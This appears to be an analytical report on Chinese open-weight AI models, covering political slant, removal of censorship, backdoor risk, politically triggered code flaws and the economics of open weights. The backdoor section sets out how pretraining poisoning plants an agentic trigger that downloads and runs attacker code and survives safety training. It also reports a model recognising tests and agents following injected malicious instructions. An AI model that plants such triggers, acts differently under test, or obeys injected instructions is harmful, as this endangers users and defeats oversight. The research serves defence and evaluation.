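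Researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe its rules for questions about China's reputation. Its reply was that it had to "follow specific guidelines", the first of which was to be positive, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up, so this reply is weaker evidence than its actual answers about China.

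Companies can also filter their services' output without changing the model's weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 and several mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly from the others, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither copy stood out on American political questions. The study doesn't establish the cause of the difference, but it shows that test results for "DeepSeek" can depend on who runs the model.

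### How slanted the Kimi and DeepSeek models are

CAISI measures slant by asking a model questions in several languages and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was less censored in English. In an earlier study with fewer questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did.

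The joint British and American assessment of K3 covered only hacking. The best measurement of K3's slant comes from *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published by the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in five languages and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). K3 is fourth of the 25 models in the main chart, behind DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max and Hy4 Preview. The chart appears to run from most to least pro-China, and the models at the other end are American.

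The score counts agreement with official positions, support for government authority, and any description of the Chinese government that looks positive "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". It therefore measures distance from a particular political viewpoint as well as factual error. A high score doesn't mean K3 constantly recites propaganda, and Ozerov found Chinese models that were highly critical of the Chinese government.

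Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused these questions and often endorsed the official position, so a test that counts only refusals would miss most of the slant. Most models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally reduced the slant. An American who tries K3 in English will therefore probably see less slant than someone who uses it in Chinese.

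Slant also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* tested models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek was vague about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, but added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

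### Perplexity's corrected DeepSeek

The American search company Perplexity had already tried Bedor's remedy in 2025, when it trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove the censorship and published the result as *R1 1776*. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, using human reviewers and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. It reported that the model was fully uncensored and as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

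Later checks supported only part of this. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored and found none of the original's censorship patterns. But two AI judges rated only 42% and 38% of the answers as factually accurate. The judges can be wrong too, and the original model mostly gave no answer to compare. Still, Perplexity had advertised "accurate, and factual information", and training a model to answer questions evidently doesn't ensure that its answers are accurate.

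*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 discussed everything at full precision. When the researchers stored its weights as eight-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics and would not explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had checked the full-precision model but was serving customers the compressed one. *R1dacted* also used Perplexity's service but found no censorship, so the two studies disagree about what customers got. Perplexity may have changed the service between the studies.

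Rounding could explain how the censorship came back. Fine-tuning changes most weights by tiny amounts, while an eight-bit number has only 256 possible values. If a change is smaller than half the distance between two of those values, rounding can undo it. This could matter even more for K3, whose weights are four-bit numbers with 16 possible values. Anyone who corrected K3 at higher precision would therefore have to test it again after compressing it.

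More recent attempts look more successful. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI published an edited version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the original censored 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese (86.7%), while the edited version censored only four. Interpretic produced these figures itself using an unnamed AI judge, and it warns that a full answer is not necessarily correct.

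A new model trained on a Chinese model's outputs may not inherit its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment by the San Francisco company CTGT, which trained a model for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

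In contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the official guidance in them. These findings are compatible, because someone who sets out to remove censorship can remove most of what they test for, while a developer who adapts a model for another purpose may leave it in place.

### Whether anyone can check the correction

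Bedor's critics on Hacker News objected that people who have only a model's weights can't properly correct it. The experiments suggest that such people can change the model's answers a great deal, though finding out what needs changing is harder.

Researchers who lack the training data and Moonshot's instructions for the later training cannot search for the material that taught K3 its positions, so they can only ask it questions and examine the answers. Interpretic's list of Chinese political questions would not catch the slant that CEIAS found in answers about other countries, and it might also miss slant in routine work. Ozerov found that some models, including an American image generator, insert official wording implying that Taiwan is part of China into ordinary tasks. Some corrected Qwen models scored better on Ozerov's test, but the original slant could "still creep out".

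Access to the training data would be of limited help, since nobody can read trillions of words, and a bias can come from millions of documents that each look harmless. The developers of closed American models don't publish their data either, and outsiders can't correct those models at all. A company that uses K3 for customer service should test the finished system on its own tasks and in its customers' languages, but it doesn't have to remove all bias. A school or a news service would need much broader tests.

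### Whether the market would reject a slanted model

Bedor finds it hard to imagine that Americans would choose a model they see as biased towards China over a "substantially similar" one with a pro-American bias. That is probably true of chatbots people use for news and history. But the argument holds only if buyers notice the slant, care about it, and have a similar alternative.

Many companies that use Chinese models have little reason to care about propaganda in them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A guest asking for a refund is unlikely to bring up Tiananmen Square, so Airbnb would lose few customers over what the model says about it. Propaganda would matter more if Airbnb later used the same model to write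 travel guides.

People often don't know which model wrote the answers they see, so they can't choose to reject it. MPF warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. Bedor also limits his prediction to the United States, and a corrected English version wouldn't help users in countries that have no corrected version of their own.

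Companies will probably correct the political slant of Chinese models where political answers are part of the product. Elsewhere, people will choose models for their price and ability, and some slant will remain. That is a reason to test the models and tell users where they come from, but a weak reason to ban the weights, since anyone who wants to correct a model needs them.

### How someone could plant a backdoor

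To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that link a trigger to a harmful action. The model learns the link, but nobody sees the action in normal use because the trigger never appears. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) warn in a November report that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and that products built on a Chinese model carry its training and behaviour with no disclosure of the model's origin.

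Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested how this could work in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They chose a trigger that could come up naturally, a file path containing the word "anthropic". When the agent saw such a path, it was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

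They used Claude to write thousands of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as forum answers, changelogs and manuals, which stated this rule as if it were normal practice. They mixed the documents into 100 billion tokens of web text, at a rate of one token in a thousand, and trained models of three sizes from scratch. After that, they trained each model on clean data in three stages, first to imitate good answers, then to prefer safe ones, and finally to carry out command-line tasks.

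The clean training did not remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it ran the malicious command at least once. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the safety stage and 92.7% at the end. The chance per attempt is much lower, but the results imply an average of at least 8% if attempts at a given request are independent. That is enough for an attacker who can wait for an agent to do thousands of jobs.

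Larger models learned the backdoor better, with a final success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Success also depended on the choice of trigger. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. They also did as well on ordinary tests as models without the backdoor (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so comparing their abilities would have given no reason for suspicion.

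The attack needs little text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a simpler backdoor, which made the model useless whenever the trigger appeared. Planting it took 250 documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model still occasionally ran the malicious command when poisoned text made up one token in 200,000, about 500,000 tokens in all, or roughly the length of three or four novels.

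An outsider could plant such documents on the public web, where American and Chinese companies both collect training text. The particular fear about Chinese models is that the developer would do this itself, perhaps on government orders. A developer can make sure its documents get into the training data, and it can add the backdoor last, after all the safety training. An American company that fine-tunes K3 on its own files would be giving it more clean training, which failed to remove the backdoor in the experiment. But K3 is 700 times as large as the biggest model in that experiment, and the researchers weren't trying to find and remove the backdoor.

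Somebody could therefore hide a backdoor in a model like K3, but there is no public evidence that anyone has. Albergotti wrote in July that nobody had confirmed the fear of backdoors in Chinese models "with any solid evidence". The House committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

### Worse code for some customers

The closest thing to evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model comes from a study of DeepSeek-R1 by the American security company CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and changed only a phrase about who the code was for. It ran the published weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. An AI judge rated how secure the code was, and it agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable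 in 91% of 85 checked cases.

Without such a phrase, 19% of R1's code had serious flaws. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The company calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the increase is 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the work. CrowdStrike calls these refusals an "intrinsic kill switch".

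The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike tried each phrase on 50 tasks, five times each, and about 68 of the 250 programs were flawed with the Tibet phrase, compared with about 48 of 250 without it. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce an increase this large about 1.5% of the time. CrowdStrike tested some 120 phrases, so about two would show such an increase even if none had any effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for R1's frequent refusals, or for the fact that the phrases with the clearest effects were the politically sensitive ones.

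Later studies found similar effects in other models. Hirundo, a company that repairs open-weight models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly for different clients, then attacked the programs. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Attacks are better evidence than an AI judge's opinion, but Hirundo chose the one with the clearest gap from eleven tasks, so the result probably overstates the effect on programming in general.

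In *What's in America's Code?*, the consulting firm Booz Allen, which works largely for the US government, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. One of the Chinese models wrote code with 130% more vulnerabilities when told it was working for the US government. Two others wrote code with 20% and 5% more, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no increase. This is the closest available result to a test of K3, and it is reassuring about code security. K2.5 did refuse some politically sensitive jobs, citing Chinese law.

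Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. It claims that every Chinese model refused the China-related jobs "in all cases", but its own chart shows no refusal rate above 80%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the trials used both cloud services and local copies, so some results may not be due to the weights. None of the models wrote a backdoor into the code.

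CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" while DeepSeek was training it to follow the party line, and that these then affected its code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Hirundo can't tell whether anyone put the gap into Qwen on purpose. After Hirundo trained the model to drop the behaviour, the three original gaps were no longer significant, but in another comparison the American contractor still got worse code than a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the model was now reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country.

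An accident is more plausible than sabotage. A saboteur would want a reliable flaw they knew how to exploit, but these models produce various flaws somewhat more often for some customers. The customer is worse off either way. Booz Allen points out that many companies test a model only once per prompt before buying it, which can't reveal a difference in averages.

### What inspection can find

Bedor is right that published weights allow tests that a closed service doesn't. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning before the model refused and could rule out an external filter. Researchers can run the same file thousands of times without anyone changing it halfway through or treating them differently from other customers. They can also look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of different models to find patterns that one has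 and another lacks. The method wasn't set up to look for politics, but it found a pattern for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3. The researchers then used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how the pattern affected the models' answers.

But that pattern was active whenever certain subjects came up, and researchers already knew what the behaviour looked like. Someone searching for a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the action. If the trigger were five random words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about three million years. Cleverer searches might find it faster, but the person who planted the backdoor can choose a trigger that defeats the search methods they know about. A trigger like the "anthropic" file path is easy to guess, but it could still be missed because a tester at another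 company would have no reason to try it.

Testers also can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Agarwal's audit of K3 for Anzen Research found that the model almost always recognised tests, even when it did nothing wrong in them. This makes good behaviour in a test less informative, though it is not a sign of a backdoor.

Finding a backdoor in K3 wouldn't fix the copies already released either. Once the trigger was public, anyone could use it against owners who hadn't heard about it. Those owners would still be better off than customers of a closed model with an undiscovered backdoor, because outside researchers can inspect an open model, although inspection is far from guaranteed to protect its owners.

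A company protects itself better by limiting what an agent can do than by inspecting the model. The attack that Hu and colleagues built would fail if the agent ran in an isolated environment and could connect only to approved addresses, because it couldn't download the malicious program. The same precautions help against weaknesses that nobody planted. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were working on. In a simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and copied out passwords.

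### The model file and the Chinese service

Many warnings about Chinese AI concern where users' data goes. When people use Moonshot's own app or service, their questions and documents go to a Chinese company, and the Chinese authorities could demand them. That risk would remain even if the model's weights contained no slant or backdoors.

Companies can avoid it by running the weights themselves or by using a host they trust. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure, and according to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that it had not paid any Chinese developer or held a contract with one. A file of weights can't send anything to China by itself, because it only supplies numbers to software that the host controls. A chatbot that produces only text therefore can't contact anyone.

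Running K3 on an American host keeps the data away from Moonshot, but any slant or backdoor in the weights remains. An agent that can run commands could still send files elsewhere, even from a server in Virginia. Customers who buy K3 through a marketplace should also check which company is running it, since hosts in several countries may offer the same weights.

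## Dumping, lost profits and who pays for open models

The economic arguments against K3 would apply even if it contained no propaganda or backdoors, because they concern the companies that compete with it. Scott Galloway thinks that by offering free AI, China is repeating its dumping of solar panels and steel. Dean Ball thinks open-weight models from any country reduce the profits that pay for new models, and that the state will end up providing AI instead of private companies.

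### What dumping requires

In the passage Bedor quotes, Galloway describes how China took over other industries. Its companies came close to Western quality, "then they cut the price by two thirds, then they own the market."

In trade law, a company dumps a product if it sells it abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than the product costs to make plus a normal profit. If the imports harm a domestic industry, the importing country may charge a duty on them. K3's weights are free in China too, so they count as dumped only under the second definition. They meet it because training K3 was expensive, but so does every piece of free software. A duty would also be hard to collect on a file that never passes through customs.

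Galloway's worry is broader than the legal definition. For the strategy to pay off, Chinese companies would have to sell below cost, drive out their rivals, and then raise prices enough to recover their losses. Kristian Stout, writing in Truth on the Market, thinks the argument nearly fails at the last step, because a lab that gives its models away has no obvious way to charge for them later.

### K3's price and the cost of a task

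K3 is free to download, but running it costs money. In the Stratechery article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson separates the one-time cost of research from the cost of running the model, which grows with every request. Publishing the weights saves other companies only the research cost.

Moonshot's price for running K3 is high by Chinese standards. The table compares output prices with the average cost of a task in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). The task cost for Fable comes from The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, which also uses Artificial Analysis data.

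| Model | Price per million output tokens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $0.04 |

Customers pay by the token, but models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job, so the price per token doesn't show what a job will cost. K3 costs half as much as Sol per output token and 60% as much per input token ($3 against $5), yet a task costs 90% as much. Assuming a similar mix of input and output, and ignoring discounts for repeated input, K3 must use between 1.5 times (0.9 ÷ 0.6) and 1.8 times (0.9 ÷ 0.5) as many tokens as Sol. Compared with Opus 4.8, K3 saves more per task than its token price suggests. Its output tokens are 40% cheaper, but its tasks are 48% cheaper.

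Failed attempts cost money too. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. K3's saving over Sol disappears if K3 succeeds less than 90% as often as Sol. K3 would break even with Fable if it succeeded about 35% as often, provided that the customer can recognise a failure at no cost.

K3 was also slower than Fable. Artificial Analysis found that it took an average of 56 minutes on a set of long office tasks, about two and a half times as long as Fable, partly because Moonshot's own service was slow. Galloway's "two thirds" is therefore about right for K3 compared with Fable, if the customer can wait, but badly wrong compared with Sol.

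### Whether Chinese companies sell below cost

The prices other companies charge for running an open model help test whether its developer is charging less than the model costs to run. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while The Economist found another company selling the same model for $0.18. That company has no reason to lose money to support Chinese industrial policy, so DeepSeek's price probably covers its running costs.

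K3's price probably does too. By November, Artificial Analysis listed 11 companies selling access to it. One of them, Doubleword, charged Moonshot's own price for immediate answers and half as much for work that could wait overnight. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from Tencent's technology news service, calls it odd that hosts with different equipment charge such similar prices, although it has no evidence that Moonshot sets them. If anything, the similarity suggests that the price includes some profit.

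Moonshot also raised its price per million output tokens from $4 for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for K3, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to undercut competitors. The price fell to $10 with K3.1 Pro in October, according to the software directory TrustList.

Government help is harder to rule out. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reports that China subsidises electricity for data centres, cutting the bills of some of the largest by up to half. Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) adds that Chinese AI companies accept lower profits to gain market share. Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't work out how much the Chinese labs depend on the state. But American hosts run the same weights on American electricity, so cheap Chinese power can't explain their prices, and any hidden subsidy in those prices would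 be in the training.

### Whether rivals would disappear and prices rise

Bedor replies to Galloway that AI lacks the physical supply chain of solar panels. If nobody in a country makes panels, it is hard to run a business there selling the silicon wafers that go into them. But an American company that fine-tunes models can work with a free Chinese model and isn't harmed by it.

This is true of the fine-tuning company, but cheap steel also helped carmakers. People who complain about dumping are usually thinking of the steelmakers. In AI, their equivalent would be the companies that train models, including American ones that want to publish theirs. Bedor's answer shows that a free model benefits some people in the United States, but it doesn't rule out harm to these companies.

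The better reply is that AI companies would find it easier to return to the market than steelmakers would. A closed steelworks loses its furnaces and its workforce. A company returning to AI could rent chips that others use for other models and start from whatever weights were public at the time. It would still need skilled researchers and a lot of money.

Publishing a model's weights also limits later price rises. If Moonshot tripled the price of K3, everyone who already had the weights could keep using them, and hosts could keep selling access under the existing licence. But AI models become outdated much faster than steel. Moonshot replaced K3 within about three months, and customers who want the newest model need the company to keep publishing weights, which it could stop doing at any time. The Economist reports that China's government is considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese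 AI, possibly including downloads.

A developer can follow a free model with a closed one, but it could charge only for what the closed model does better than the best free model, and it would compete with every other company offering something similar. Prices would rise a long way only if the other Chinese labs also stopped publishing, American open models fell well behind, and the closed American labs had left the market or charged even more. Any one of these could happen, but Galloway's argument requires all three.

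His account of China's intentions may still be partly right. Lambert thinks Chinese economic planners want people to adopt AI first so that Chinese companies can profit later, as they did with cars and solar power. Thompson suggests they could profit without raising prices, because a company can give away one product to increase demand for another it sells. China leads in making robots and other physical goods, and cheap AI makes those goods more useful. That strategy could hurt American AI companies badly, but American customers would keep the free models.

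### How open models could reduce investment

Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a text that onusoz (2026) reposted in full while disagreeing with it. Ball thinks accelerationists, who want AI to develop as quickly as possible, work against their own goal when they support open weights, because such models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. His argument doesn't depend on anyone selling below cost.

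A closed lab charges more than it costs to run its model and spends the difference on research. Once someone publishes a model nearly as good, any cloud company can sell it without having paid for the research. Competition then pushes the price towards the running cost, and the closed lab has to lower its own price, which leaves less money for its next model. Lambert agrees with Ball about this and adds that investors will expect lower profits and so lend or invest less.

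How much a closed lab loses to a free model depends on how long the lab's lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a free equivalent arrives. The lab needs six months to recover the development cost. If the free model arrives after four, the lab loses $1 billion.

Stout objects that Ball can't claim both that the best models are valuable and that free ones will destroy the investment needed to build them. The example shows that both can be true, because customers may pay a great deal for the best model, but not for long enough to recover the investment. Stout is more convincing about what happens to the value afterwards. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, and investment moved to products built on it, including Android and most cloud computing, from which companies have made a lot of money.

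Lambert thinks a slowdown would be good on balance because it would leave more time to deal with difficult new abilities before they arrive and would stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. He also expects cheaper models to spread AI through the rest of the economy faster, though the spread would be slow at first because each business has to adapt a model to its own work. He doubts the effect will be strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

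Ball and Lambert therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether its result is bad. Bedor doesn't respond directly to either. His view that countries should aim to absorb AI rather than race to build it fits Lambert's position, but he doesn't discuss where the money for better models would come from if the leading labs earned less.

### Thompson's case that the leading labs will cope

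Thompson thinks economic fears about K3 are exaggerated. He expects that several models will soon do equally well at many ordinary jobs, such as building a simple business application, and that the company with the lowest costs will then make the most money. In his example, supplier A can make ten units of a product at $10 each, supplier B ten at $15, and supplier C ten at $20. If customers want 25 units at $20, all three suppliers charge $20. A makes a profit of $100, B makes $50, and C sells the last five units at cost.

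He believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are in A's position. They reach each level of ability months before anyone else, so they have more time to reduce the cost of running models at that level, and they have the best models to help with the work. Their prices are high because there aren't enough chips to meet demand. He expects that with more chips they would charge less and make up for it by selling far more, because he thinks sales will grow faster than the cost of training.

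The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. If each supplier in the example had also spent $120 on research, A would have lost money despite having the lowest costs. Ball's fear would be justified if training costs kept growing faster than sales.

Thompson also expects customers to stay with the tools they know. He calls Claude Code and its OpenAI equivalent, Codex, "quite sticky", and thinks people who aren't programmers will be even less likely to switch. Bedor disagrees in a footnote, which mistakenly credits the passage to another writer, Derek Thompson. He argues that people stay with these tools as they stay with Coke or Pepsi, because the alternatives are about equal in price and quality. He says a small difference in price, quality or reliability would make them leave.

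The comparison doesn't help Bedor much, because Coca-Cola and PepsiCo have made large profits for decades from drinks that are easy to imitate. The evidence from companies supports him better. Gordon reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM models. DoorDash moved simpler programming work to Kimi. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, built its own model on top of Kimi.

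In these cases, though, managers changed the model, and some of the employees may have kept the same tool. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users of Claude Code or Codex leave when a cheaper tool appears. Programmers can probably switch as easily as Bedor thinks, but nobody has tested whether accountants and lawyers will.

### What happened to usage and investment

Customers moved towards Chinese models in 2026. On OpenRouter, use of models from the top American and Chinese labs was about equal in May. According to The Economist, use of the American models rose by two thirds in June, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. That would give the Chinese models about 64% of the combined total. Gordon reports that in one week of July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter.

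OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare and switch between models, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. If the remaining 43% of tokens cost ten times as much on average, Chinese models would have received only about 12% of the spending. Because use of both groups rose in June, some of the Chinese growth was probably new work that nobody would have paid Anthropic to do.

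Open-weight models also appealed to companies for reasons other than price. Fable had been unavailable for three weeks after the American government tried to keep foreigners from using it, and The Economist found that this made companies nervous about relying on a single lab and more willing to try open-weight models.

Investors reacted to K3 much as Ball's argument would predict. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, by Gordon's account, and an index of chip companies fell 1.6%. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* says K3 pushed the index into a bear market. A bear market normally means a fall of at least 20% from a recent high, so most of the decline must have happened on other days. Z.ai, a Chinese company that also publishes its models, was hit hardest. Its shares fell 40% in two days, which suggests that investors thought its customers would switch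 easily.

The fall in share prices didn't lead to a visible fall in spending. On 31 August, Anthropic signed a cloud computing agreement worth about $35 billion with Lambda, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, and it planned to rent a further $45 billion of capacity elsewhere. In November it sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market launch ever. Open models had not stopped the leading labs from raising money by December, though investment might have been higher without K3.

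### "AI communism" and who pays for training

Bedor quotes Ball's line about "full AI communism" only up to the words "public good". Ball goes on to say in the same sentence that AI will "ultimately be provided by the state as a kind of 'digital public infrastructure'". The "dystopian hellscape" Ball describes is one where the government provides AI, so Bedor's joke about free AI for everyone doesn't address Ball's objection.

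Ball argues that if free models take away the profit from training, private companies will stop paying for it. Governments would then have to fund the next model, because only they have both enough money and a reason to give the result away. As evidence, he recalls that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre with an "eleven or twelve-figure" budget (at least $10 billion). They wanted start-ups to train models there at a subsidy and then publish them.

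Stout answers that a public good needn't come from the state. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep people from using it. Open-source software fits that definition, and private companies and volunteers supply most of it.

Published weights are a public good in this sense, but the chips that run them are not, because computing capacity used for one customer isn't available to another at the same time. Companies therefore still compete to run K3 for paying customers. Even if governments paid for all training, much of the AI business could remain an ordinary market.

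Artzi explains that the comparison with open-source software is weaker for training. Such software depends mainly on labour, which programmers can choose to donate, but training a model also takes huge amounts of hardware and electricity, which individual volunteers can't readily supply. He adds that if Chinese developers did copy from closed American models, the closed labs have been paying part of the cost of developing open ones.

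Artzi's point is compatible with Bedor's case that companies have reasons to share the cost of a common AI model, but it means they would have to spend more than they do on Linux. A company can let a few engineers improve Linux without much thought, while a strong new model is a major investment that somebody has to approve.

### The companies that have paid so far

Chip makers have the simplest motive of Bedor's four groups. Nvidia has expanded its Nemotron family of open models, and Axios describes this as a bet that customisable AI will sell more of Nvidia's chips and software. Artzi also sees a defensive reason. If many small companies train and run models, none of them will be big enough to design its own chips.

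Start-ups have also kept releasing models. Thinking Machines released Inkling the day before Moonshot announced K3, and had published small versions of Inkling 2 by December. But Fortune reports that the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for Inkling's later training. This supports Bedor's point that American start-ups can build on Chinese models, though it does not show that Thinking Machines could have built Inkling without them.

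The biggest American contribution came on 1 December, when Amazon (2026) published Ergo. Amazon says customers told it that open weights gave them control over their AI. It also has commercial reasons, since it can give away the weights and still earn money each time a customer runs them on its machines. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes how Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service and programming tool. A faster version runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard one.

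Amazon's comparison gives an idea of what these motives have produced. It includes two closed models, and the scores are in per cent:

| Model | Developer | Weights | DeepSWE (software engineering) | Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon | open | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | open | 67.3 | 2.9 |
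| Muse Spark Open | Meta | open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 |

The best open models match the closed ones on this programming test but are far behind on scientific research. On a private set of programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, so the closed labs still had a performance advantage they could charge more for.

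The evidence for Bedor's other two groups is weaker. He expected large customers to help develop open models, but Coinbase and DoorDash have mostly used models that others paid for. Amazon fits the description better, though it is also a cloud company and a chip maker. Bedor also named two advertising companies, Meta and Google. Meta has published a model, but nothing shows that advertising was the reason. Google still sells its Gemini models as a closed service.

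### How Moonshot pays for its models

Moonshot relies heavily on investors. It raised more than $2 billion in May from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had already invested. By September, Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong. Some of the money therefore comes from the Chinese state, but most of the named investors are private companies and funds.

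Moonshot's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in March to more than $300 million in mid-June, according to TMTPost, with over 70% coming from developers who pay to use the models through its service. DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026) reports $1 billion for August and a target of $2 billion by the end of the year, but it is an automatically generated news brief, so the August figure may be unreliable. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which exaggerates a company's income if that month was unusually good.

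Moonshot is also trying to earn money when other companies host K3. It asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting the model, in talks that were at an early stage in August, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Sacra reports that some smaller hosts had already signed revenue-sharing agreements. If the three companies sold $1 billion of K3 services a year on those terms, Moonshot would receive up to $300 million without buying any chips to run the model.

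This is the best evidence against Ball's claim that open weights lead to state provision, since it gives a private company a way to profit from a model that anyone can download. It works only because K3's licence lets Moonshot charge large hosts, so it is a weaker example of the free, shared software that Bedor has in mind. TMTPost concludes that Moonshot still needs outside investors to fund its next model, because it must pay for training before the old model has earned enough.

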